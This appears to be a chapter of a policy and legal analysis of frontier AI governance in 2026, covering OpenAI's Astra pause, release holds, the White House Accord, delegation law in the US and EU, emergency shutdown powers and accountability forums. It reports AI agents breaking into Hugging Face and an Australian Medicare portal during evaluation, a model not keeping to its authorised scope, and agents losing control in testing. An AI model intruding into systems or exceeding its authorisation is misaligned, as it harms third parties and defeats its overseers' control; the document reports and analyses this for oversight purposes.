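OpenAI changed its safety rules quickly after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Another unreleased model, Astra, added to the pressure. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Astra being "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a Critical model can, with little or no human help, find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on them. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

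By 18 August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

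OpenAI seems to have paused before its framework strictly required it to, which is to its credit. The framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the Critical level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In August, OpenAI had only preliminary evidence about Astra, and it didn't formally classify the model as Critical until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

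OpenAI hasn't said who decided to pause the work. The advisory group may have recommended the pause, or the board committee may have insisted on it. The company's announcements use "we", and its executives explained the pause without describing how the company decided on it. Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, said work would stay paused for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

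OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after calling it Critical. OpenAI's framework permits this if safeguards have reduced the risk enough, and the company's leadership decides whether they have.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, contains some of the new rules. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal uses of them that involve tools. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. These rules are more specific than most commitments in the companies' frameworks, and an auditor could easily check several of them. However, the post says only that decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, and does not require it.

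The April 2025 framework still appears to be the latest full version OpenAI has published, so outsiders have to work out the current rules from it and newer posts. It's unclear who is writing the replacement. Under the first framework, from 2023, OpenAI made a Preparedness team responsible for maintaining it. In December 2025, the company was looking for a head of preparedness to lead the framework's strategy and execution, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). It has since broken up the group that assessed catastrophic risks, as The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports.

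### Two companies hold back releases

On 28 September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI confirmed in November that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

OpenAI hasn't said which standard the model failed or who stopped its release. If the board committee did, that would be the first known use of its power under the agreements with the attorneys general. If Altman did, that would be good evidence of his own caution but would show nothing about the committee.

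The case is also a fairly easy test, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to wait. A harder test would be a model that did exactly what its users asked and sold well, but gave too much help with biological weapons.

Two months later, on 30 November, Anthropic announced a broader decision to pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Chief executive Dario Amodei explained the decision in an essay. The scaling policy allows the company to pause whenever it thinks this is wise, so it didn't need to find that a model had crossed a threshold.

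The pause is more impressive because Anthropic had begun promoting its shares to investors on 10 November, ahead of its stock market listing, when bad commercial news is especially unwelcome. But it is less impressive because Anthropic had released its most capable models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. A short pause so soon after a major release would cost the company little money, though a long one could cost it a great deal.

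### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". He said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

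In corporate finance, internal controls are procedures that make sure staff follow the rules, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment. The equivalent at an AI company might be a system that stops employees from releasing a model until somebody has signed off on its safety tests. An auditor can check whether the system works, and a board committee can deal with any problems the auditor finds.

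The accord probably changes little at board level for OpenAI, which already has a committee with the power to halt a release. Google would have to change more if it relies on the AGI Futures Council, which includes both directors and the managers they are supposed to oversee. Outside auditors could matter more at all of the companies. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside review, but it covers only whether the company followed its own procedures.

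An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. If that standard is each company's own framework, the accord will only add another compliance audit. To make the accord more demanding, the companies or the government would have to agree on common minimum requirements.

### Should boards have the final word?

Company insiders have much better access to a model than anyone else. They can see internal tests that failed and talk to the engineers who ran them. Anthropic also requires that at least 200 employees see the full risk report, which makes it harder for executives to hide a serious problem.

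Companies can also act quickly. OpenAI announced its finding about Astra the day after reaching it, and restricted work on the model within days. The EU's AI Office didn't send its first formal requests for information until late August. State agencies in California and New York can't block a release, so usually only the company itself can stop one in time.

The main problem is that the people who make these decisions have strong reasons to favour release. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the internal safety advisers work for the chief executive. Many employees also own shares. An officer with $50 million in shares would lose $2 million if a delay cut the company's value by 4%.

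Even a nonprofit owner can have a financial reason to avoid safety delays. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of OpenAI, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. A delay that cut the company's value by 5% would have reduced that stake by $6.5 billion, money the Foundation could otherwise spend on charity. The rule that directors must ignore profits on safety questions is meant to keep such losses from influencing them, but it's hard to prove what a director considered. Anthropic's trustees have no shares, so they are better placed to be independent, but they have a vote only when the company relies on a marginal risk argument.

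Competition affects everyone in the company, including honest directors. A board that delays a model may lose customers and staff to a competitor with weaker safeguards. Because of this risk, directors can persuade themselves, sometimes correctly, that releasing the model is the responsible choice.

Boards are therefore a good last check on a release, but they are poorly suited to deciding how much risk the public should bear. They would be a better check if an independent committee had to approve the release of any model that crossed a serious threshold, instead of hearing about it afterwards. Companies should also publish who made each of these decisions and under which clause. This would have answered most of the open questions about GPT-6.1 Astra without revealing technical secrets.

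Anthropic must publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, so it can amend the policy without warning. A company could instead promise 30 days' notice before weakening a rule, while remaining free to tighten one immediately. That would give employees, trustees and regulators time to object before the first release under the weaker rule.

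## Legal limits on delegation and what courts can review

A company board can rewrite its own safety policy whenever it likes, but constitutions and treaties limit how much rule-writing power a government can delegate. Courts can enforce those limits by striking down the delegation itself or through *judicial review*, in which they examine whether the delegate made a particular rule or decision lawfully.

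No court has applied these limits to the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, or to New York's RAISE Act. Any view of how either would fare in court is a prediction based on cases about other subjects, such as coal, air pollution and telephone services.

### How much Congress must decide itself

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which can't pass it on. But Congress can let an agency work out the details of a law if it gives the agency an *intelligible principle* to follow. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the latest major test of this limit, the Supreme Court said that Congress must make clear the general policy the agency has to pursue and the boundaries of its power. The Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. The Harvard Law Review's commentary *FCC v. Consumers' Research* calls the doctrine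 "remarkably lax".

The 2025 case was about subsidies for phone and internet services. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect the money from telecommunications companies but set no rate or maximum. The advocacy group Consumers' Research argued that this amounted to an unlimited power to tax. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the FCC answered that the statute listed six principles for the subsidies and specified who had to pay and what the money was for. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three and did not require Congress to name a figure.

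The FRONTIER Act's benchmark for private verifiers would probably pass too. It sets a general policy of balancing benefits against catastrophic risk, and the definitions of catastrophic risk and of a "very large" developer limit its scope.

The benchmark doesn't fix how much risk is too much, but Congress can leave that open without breaching the Constitution, even if choosing a level would be better policy. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Court rejected a similar objection to the Clean Air Act, which told regulators to set whatever limits on pollution were "requisite to protect the public health". The Court said it had never demanded a precise criterion for how much of a regulated harm was too much.

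A more promising objection concerns the scope of the delegated power. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that how much discretion an agency may have depends on the scope of its power, according to Notice & Comment, a Yale Journal on Regulation blog. Congress would therefore have to give more guidance for power over a whole industry than for power over a small technical detail. This objection is a bigger problem for the bill's "minimum requirements" for developers' frameworks than for the verifiers' benchmark, because the bill states no target level of risk for the frameworks.

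Even then, a court would probably read the power narrowly instead of striking it down. Justice Elena Kagan took a similar approach for the majority in 2025, when she cited a recent case on statutory interpretation and read the FCC's powers more narrowly, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research*. If a judge decided that "minimum requirements" meant only a list of headings that every framework must have, the provision would survive, but the Under Secretary couldn't use it to set a minimum level of safety. A developer that challenged the provision could therefore get most of what it wanted even if it lost its constitutional argument.

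Kavanaugh also left open whether he would view a delegation to a truly independent agency differently, according to SCOTUSblog. Such a distinction wouldn't affect the FRONTIER Act much, because the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary and the bill doesn't protect the Under Secretary from dismissal.

### Private bodies that act under an agency

Constitutional limits are stricter when Congress gives power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, with the agreement of most miners' representatives, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. Mine owners who had never agreed to those hours had to follow limits set by their competitors. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form".

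Congress rewrote the coal law so that private boards only proposed minimum prices, which a public commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940).

Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases, compares the FCC's arrangement with this second coal law. A private company projects the cost of the subsidies and the telecommunications companies' revenue. The FCC then reviews the figures, changes them if necessary and sets the rate. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*, the Court treated the company's work as non-binding advice. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson went further and doubted whether the Constitution separately bars private delegation at all.

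Horse racing is a closer comparison for AI verifiers. In 2020, Congress let a private authority write safety and anti-doping rules for racetracks. A federal appeals court ruled this unconstitutional in 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission could check the rules against the statute but couldn't change the policy behind them. Congress then gave the commission power to change the rules, and two appeals courts upheld the rule-writing part of the law.

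The FRONTIER Act's use of verifiers would probably survive a challenge under these cases. An official would approve the verifiers' methods, and they would normally only recommend changes. They would also be independent of the AI industry, so developers wouldn't be taking orders from competitors, the way the coal companies were.

Two details could still cause trouble. First, the bill lets the Under Secretary approve or refuse a plan but doesn't clearly allow the official to rewrite it, although the power to set minimum requirements for assessments partly makes up for this. Second, the Under Secretary's rules must cover when corrective action is mandatory. If they required a developer to do whatever its verifier recommended, a private organisation would be issuing binding orders. It would be safest for an official to confirm each recommendation before it became compulsory.

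In these cases, courts consider the fairly formal question of who has the final decision, not whether the official understood what the private body proposed. If a small federal office approved a biology test that it couldn't evaluate, it would repeat one of the failures in the Boeing case, but the arrangement could still be constitutional.

### Who interprets an unclear statute

Until 2024, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice known as *Chevron deference*. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to regulate as "appropriate", but judges decide how far that discretion extends and whether the agency used it sensibly.

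Suppose the Under Secretary required every framework to treat a model as too dangerous to release if it doubles beginners' success on a harmless laboratory task, and a developer sued. The judge would first have to decide, without deferring to the Under Secretary, whether "minimum requirements" can include a rule about a framework's substance. The bill's wording allows either answer.

The developer could also cite the *major questions doctrine*, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency makes a decision of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court used it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to stop the environmental regulator from pushing power companies away from coal. Notice & Comment suggests that the Court hasn't tightened the intelligible-principle test because this doctrine and the end of Chevron deference already limit agencies. A rule that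 could keep a leading AI model off the market would be an obvious target for this challenge. Congress could prevent much of this argument by stating that minimum requirements may include limits on dangerous capabilities.

If the judge accepted that the Under Secretary had the power, the dispute would move to the choice of doubling. Courts can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for instance because the agency ignored important evidence or never explained its choice, but they are usually reluctant to overrule an agency's technical predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The Under Secretary could probably defend doubling with limited evidence, but would have to explain why the limit was set there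 and not at, for example, a tenfold improvement.

In the 1980 *Benzene* case, the Supreme Court set aside a rule that cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one, because the federal workplace safety agency had not found that the old level posed a significant risk. The leading opinion suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly not significant and that a one-in-a-thousand chance might well be, but it left the agency to decide where between them to draw the line. A court could similarly require the Under Secretary to estimate a biological risk before limiting it, without deciding how much of that risk is acceptable.

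### New York's own limit

New York's courts apply their own test to state agencies, from *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987). A state health council had used its general power over public health to restrict smoking in many indoor public places. The state's highest court struck down the restrictions because the council had made policy instead of carrying it out. Four things pointed that way:

- the council had weighed health against business interests, for example by exempting bars;
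- it had written the rules on a clean slate, without guidance from the legislature;
- the legislature had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the same subject;
- the rules hadn't needed much health expertise.

In 2014, the same court relied on this test when it struck down New York City's 16-ounce limit on servings of sugary drinks.

If DIGIT, the office that carries out the RAISE Act, set a biological-weapon threshold, the rule would be vulnerable under *Boreali*. The office would have to weigh a model's danger against the benefits of releasing it, and the act gives no guidance on how to balance them. The legislative history also weighs against DIGIT. The version of the act that Gov. Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the final version dropped that prohibition. Of the four *Boreali*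 factors, only the last clearly favours DIGIT, since choosing a threshold would need real expertise. Courts use the factors as guides and don't just count them, but a court would probably decide that DIGIT had gone too far.

A rule requiring developers to state their own tests and thresholds clearly would be much safer legally. The legislature already requires them to publish this kind of information, so DIGIT would only decide how much detail they must give.

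Developers could still challenge a disclosure rule on constitutional grounds. xAI sued over a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, arguing among other things that the law took its trade secrets without compensation. On 5 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had described its secrets only in general terms. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* stresses that he didn't decide that the law was constitutional, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty. A developer that wanted to keep its biological threshold secret would face the same problem, since several of its competitors publish theirs.

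### What the EU treaties let legislators delegate

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legislators to define the aims, content, scope and duration of each power they give the European Commission to adopt delegated acts. Article 291 covers the Commission's implementing acts, which can add detail to a law but can't change or supplement it.

Legislators must decide the essential parts themselves. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled rules that gave border guards powers over boats at sea, including to stop and search them. It held that the legislature had to make such rules because they required political choices and affected people's fundamental rights.

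How much risk of mass death the public should bear also looks like a political choice. Under the AI Act, the Commission can write common rules for model providers by implementing act if there is no adequate code of practice. If those rules set a numerical limit on catastrophic risk, a provider could argue that only Parliament and the Council can choose that number. The Commission could reply that the Act already requires providers to mitigate systemic risk and that the number only makes this duty concrete. No court has decided the point. If the provider won, the result would be rather strange, because each provider would go on choosing its own level of risk while the treaty stopped the Commission from choosing one for all of them.

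### Meroni and the ban on short selling

EU law also limits which powers officials can delegate to outside bodies. In *Meroni* (1958), an Italian steel company challenged payments demanded by two private bodies that ran a scrap-metal subsidy scheme for the EU's predecessor. The Court of Justice held that officials could delegate only clearly defined executive powers that a court could check against objective criteria, not wide discretion to make policy.

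The Court loosened this rule in a 2014 case about short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. An EU law let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) temporarily ban the practice in an emergency. The United Kingdom argued that this gave ESMA too much discretion. The Court disagreed because ESMA was a public EU body, the law set conditions for a ban, and courts could review how ESMA applied them.

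This suggests the EU could create an agency with power to suspend dangerous AI models, as long as the law defined the emergency and the agency's options. Letting a private verifier choose the acceptable level of risk would be harder to defend under *Meroni*. The AI Office doesn't raise the issue because it is part of the Commission. The experts who wrote the code of practice probably don't either, since their text isn't binding, but the argument against their role would be stronger if the Commission started treating the code as compulsory.

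### Standards and other soft law in the EU courts

Harmonised standards come from private bodies too, but the Court of Justice treats them as part of EU law. *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016) began when a Dublin youth centre cracked because the crushed stone under its floors had swollen. The contractor sued the supplier, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the European standard for the stone. The Court held that it could, because the Commission had requested the standard and published its reference, and following it had legal effects.

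In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit groups asked the Commission for free copies of toy-safety standards. The Court held that an overriding public interest justified giving people access to the standards, because people need to be able to read the law that applies to them. Access also makes a standard easier to challenge, since a parents' group, for example, would struggle to object to a test it had not seen.

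Neither ruling settled whether the Court can annul a bad standard. The most promising target for a challenge would be the Commission's decision to publish the standard's reference, because that decision is an official act and gives the standard its legal effect.

*Soft law*, such as guidelines and recommendations, is harder to challenge in court. In *Belgium v Commission* (2018), Belgium tried to annul a Commission recommendation on protecting online gamblers. The Court of Justice refused to hear the case because the recommendation was not meant to be binding, and nobody can bring a direct action against an EU measure that has no binding effects. In *FBF v ACPR* (2021), French banks challenged European banking guidelines indirectly, by suing the French regulator that had agreed to apply them. The French court asked the Court of Justice whether the guidelines were valid. The Court reviewed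 whether the European Banking Authority had exceeded its powers and decided that it hadn't.

A direct challenge to the EU's code of practice or to the AI Office's guidelines would therefore probably fail. The banks' indirect route may not help model providers much, because it needs a dispute in a national court and the Commission itself enforces the duties on providers of general-purpose models. A provider would probably have to wait for a Commission decision against it, such as a fine, and challenge that in the EU courts, where it could argue that the Commission had wrongly treated a departure from the code as a breach of the Act. Someone who thought the code was too weak would have no such decision to challenge.

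### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Ordinary review takes months or years, which is too slow if a model is about to cause a disaster. Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model first and defend the decision afterwards. An order could cover training and internal use as well as public release. It would work as follows:

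1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a *provisional order*. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decides in writing that there is no time.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The developer can see the information behind the order, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
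3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. To continue the restrictions, the Secretary must issue a *final order* first, with a written finding that gives the facts and main reasons.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but must make a new finding each time.
5. The developer can challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., with an appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The court must set a schedule within ten days, but the order remains in force unless the court suspends it.

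Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March and the developer asks for a hearing on 11 March. The decision is due by 10 April. If the Secretary issues a final order on 12 April, the developer can go to court that day, six weeks after it had to stop using the model. The final order would last until 11 July unless the Secretary renewed it.

The delay is defensible in a real emergency, since a judge who suspended an order too early could allow a catastrophe. Developers also have substantial protections. The Secretary must lift an order once the risk has passed, must send every order to Congress within three days, and can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. But the Secretary may choose who conducts the hearing, so the hearing isn't an independent check.

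The bill's main weakness is that some provisional orders might never reach a court. Apart from certain constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, and the Secretary could instead let the provisional order lapse on day 45. The Secretary could therefore block a model's release for six weeks without having to justify the decision to a judge. The public might not know either, because the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones. Congress could fix the lack of review by letting the developer ask the court for a ruling after the order lapses.

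The bill also sets a lower standard than the word "emergency" suggests. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. A model with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of enabling a mass-casualty attack arguably presents that risk today, even if nobody is planning an attack. A developer could argue that "imminent" must refer to the harm itself, and after *Loper Bright* a judge would settle the question without deferring to the Secretary. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence", but in federal contracting the phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a fairly low standard.

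The private verifiers would weigh a model's benefits against its risks, but Section 8 doesn't use that test. A model could therefore pass its verifier's assessment because its benefits are large, and the Secretary could still suspend it. Once the order is final, the judge could set it aside only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, so a reasonable explanation would usually be enough to uphold it.

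The maximum penalty for disobeying an order is $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violated one could face ten years in prison. The developer couldn't defend itself against a penalty by arguing that a final order was invalid, so it would have to challenge the order separately. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), which concerned wartime price controls, the Supreme Court accepted a similar restriction because defendants had been able to challenge the rules in a special court. That reasoning wouldn't justify a penalty for violating a provisional order that no court could ever review.

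The section would also bar federal officials, including the President, from using any other means to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If an official tried, the developer could go straight to the Washington court.

### California's proposed shutdown order

California has proposed a similar power with earlier access to a judge. In September 2026, Gov. Newsom asked state agencies how the law could require developers to include a "kill switch", an idea from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The November recommendations would require developers to have verified plans for shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

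The state power applies when a company refuses to contain its own system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which summarises an Anadolu Agency report, gives the most detail on how an order would work.

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 (proposed bill) | California's recommendations (no bill yet) |
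|---|---|---|
| Who issues the order | Secretary of Commerce | State officials |
| What justifies it | Imminent catastrophic risk | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control |
| How far it can go | Any suspension or restriction | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat |
| How long it lasts | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Until the danger has passed |
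| When a court can act | After a final order, except on certain constitutional claims | As soon as the developer seeks a temporary injunction |
| What happens afterwards | Reports to Congress | The state's emergency office investigates and updates its safety guidance |

In both schemes, the order takes effect before a judge has considered it. California's version gives a developer much better protection against a mistake, because a judge could suspend a mistaken order within days. The risk is that a judge with no AI expertise will suspend a justified one. California's approach still seems better, because judges regularly decide urgent cases about technical subjects, and the state could reduce the risk by having its experts' evidence ready when it issues the order. But California should copy the federal bill's fixed time limits, so that officials have to justify a shutdown again before extending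 it.

The wording of any California bill will matter a lot. For instance, officials would find it much easier to produce "credible" evidence than "compelling" evidence. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will move quickly to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

The FRONTIER Act might not affect this power, because its bar on new state obligations doesn't mention emergency shutdowns. The rule that makes section 8 the only route applies to federal officials, not states. A developer could still argue that a state shutdown interfered with the federal scheme, for example if the Secretary of Commerce had examined the same model and decided not to act.

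### Who can challenge what

Courts are more likely to hear a claim that a safety rule is too strict than a claim that it is too weak. To sue in a US federal court, a person must usually show a concrete injury that the court can remedy. A developer can easily do this when a rule forces it to delay a model. Someone who thinks the rule is too weak has a much harder case, because a small increase in everyone's risk of dying in an epidemic may not count as an injury. Similarly, private parties in the EU courts can normally challenge a general measure only if it affects them directly, and sometimes only if it singles them out.

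Courts can also order an agency to act if it misses a legal deadline. If the Under Secretary didn't issue the framework rules within 180 days, someone with a concrete injury could sue to get them finished, but the court couldn't write the rules itself.

| Instrument | Who can challenge it | Where | On what grounds | Can a court review its content directly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agency rule | Developers and others with a concrete injury | Federal court | The rule is unconstitutional, goes beyond the statute, skipped a required procedure or is arbitrary | Yes |
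| New York agency rule | People and companies that the rule harms | State court | The agency made policy itself (*Boreali*), broke procedure or acted arbitrarily | Yes |
| EU delegated act | Member states, Parliament, the Council and directly affected companies | EU courts | The Commission exceeded its power, decided an essential matter or broke procedure | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Probably nobody directly; a provider can contest a Commission decision that relies on it | EU courts | The Commission misapplied the AI Act | No |
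| EU harmonised standard | Directly affected companies can try to contest the Commission's decision to publish its reference; parties to a national case can ask for an interpretation | EU courts, sometimes through a national court | The standard doesn't meet the law's requirements, or the Commission broke procedure | Not clearly |
| Verifier's method under the FRONTIER Act, proposed | A developer or rejected applicant with a concrete injury can contest the Under Secretary's licensing decision | Federal court | The decision goes beyond the statute or is arbitrary | No |
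| Company policy under SB 53 | California's attorney general | State court | The developer broke its framework or made false statements about it | No; a court can't strike down a framework for being too weak |

No court directly reviews the content of the code of practice, a verifier's method or a company policy, and it is unsettled whether a court can annul a harmonised standard. For frontier models, the code and the companies' policies contain most of the current decisions about acceptable risk. A provider in Europe that sets a reckless threshold for biological risk can expect the AI Office to object, and a court could then review the AI Office's decision. Under SB 53, no court would have a reason to examine the same threshold as long as the developer kept to it.

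## Accountability when no court reviews the rules

Regulators, members of parliament, attorneys general and outside evaluators can question a frontier developer about decisions that no court reviews, but only a minority of them can punish the developer for a bad answer.

### Two tests from political theory

In a widely used 2007 definition, the political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a *forum*, which can be a person or an institution. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A company that posts a new safety policy online has explained itself, but it isn't accountable for the policy in Bovens's sense if nobody can question it or impose consequences for a bad one.

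Under SB 53, a developer such as OpenAI is accountable for breaking its own framework but not for writing a weak one.

The other test is legitimacy, whether a rule-writer has a good claim to be obeyed. Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, distinguished two sources. *Input* legitimacy comes from giving the people affected a say, for example through elections, and *output* legitimacy comes from solving their problems. In 2013, Vivien Schmidt added *throughput* legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between input and output is open, competent and fair. She argued that participation and good results can each partly make up for a lack of the other, but a good process can't make up for a lack of either. A corrupt or incompetent process damages both input and output legitimacy.

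The EU's code of practice does moderately well on this test, because its drafters consulted widely and published each draft, though Parliament had no vote and model providers got extra access. It's too early to judge its results. Anthropic's scaling policy has almost no public input, and its changelog only partly shows how decisions are made, because it leaves out the directors' votes.

### Who can question a developer

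| Substitute for court review | Forum | What the forum can see | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons for changing a rule | Customers, staff, journalists and other readers | The new text and the company's justification | Criticism, lost business, resignations |
| Incident reports | California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's DIGIT, the EU's AI Office | Incidents that the developer has noticed and that meet the legal definition | Usually only a referral or fine for failing to report; the AI Office can also demand safeguards |
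| Whistleblower protection | Attorneys general, the AI Office | Whatever the employee knows, including unpublished tests | An investigation, which may lead to a penalty |
| Reports to legislatures | State legislators | In California, anonymised totals; in New York, DIGIT's yearly report from 2028 | A new statute |
| Parliamentary hearings | A committee of members | Testimony and documents, mostly from the company | Bad publicity and recommendations |
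| Enforcement by attorneys general | The attorney general, then a court | Documents obtained by subpoena | Fines, and under some general laws, court orders and loss of profits |
| Liability suits | A court | Documents that each side must hand over | Compensation |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators and whoever receives their reports | Under the companies' pledges, roughly what an employee sees | Nothing binding |

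The first row is the weakest, because a company doesn't have to answer anyone who finds its justification poor.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

An incident report reaches a regulator only if the law counts the event as an incident. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report most of these, because the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

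This leaves out near misses, which are often the best warning a regulator gets. American aviation has had a confidential reporting system for them since the 1970s, run by NASA so that pilots don't have to admit mistakes to the agency that licenses them. In November 2026, Gov. Newsom's expert panel proposed that California widen its reporting duty and shorten the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, CalMatters reported. The wider duty would probably help more than the shorter deadline. A developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and according to the California Department of Justice's complaint, OpenAI claimed that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

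New York will receive confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use only internally. Narayan (2026) proposes, in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, sending such reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. More officials could then ask questions, though most would still have no power over the developer.

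Whistleblowers can go further than incident reports by complaining about the rule itself. SB 53 protects safety staff even when no rule has been broken, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who thinks a biological-weapon threshold is reckless can therefore take the evidence to the attorney general, though the attorney general would need another law to act on it.

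Newsom's panel also wants to protect contractors and former employees. This seems worthwhile, since a safety researcher who has just resigned may know a lot and no longer fear losing the job. In New York, Attorney General Letitia James opened a confidential portal for AI workers in September, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. The portal is useful only if workers dare to use it, and California alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, though no court has tested that claim.

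### The Australian hearing

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a private statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The company said the agent had been looking for answers during an evaluation and had not reached personal health records.

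A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who apologised and said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

The hearing met the first two parts of Bovens's test, because OpenAI had to explain itself and committee members could question its answers. The committee had no formal power to punish the company. Australian committees can usually summon witnesses, but a summons has little force in California. The committee also relied on OpenAI for its facts. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known if the company hadn't reported it.

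Still, the pressure around the hearing seems to have had some effect. Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately, even with incomplete information, and that it had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. He said the company had been trying to find "a standard to apply to our voluntary actions", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. In other words, OpenAI had been writing its own rule about when to warn a foreign government. It told the committee it would welcome a mandatory rule, which the Australian government is considering.

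The hearing also exposed a gap in legitimacy. Australians elect the committee, but it has little power over a test environment in California, and they can't vote for the Californian officials who have much more power over OpenAI. The Australian government has set up a taskforce on the breaches and is considering whether they broke Australian law, so a formal penalty may still follow.

### New York's enforcement unit

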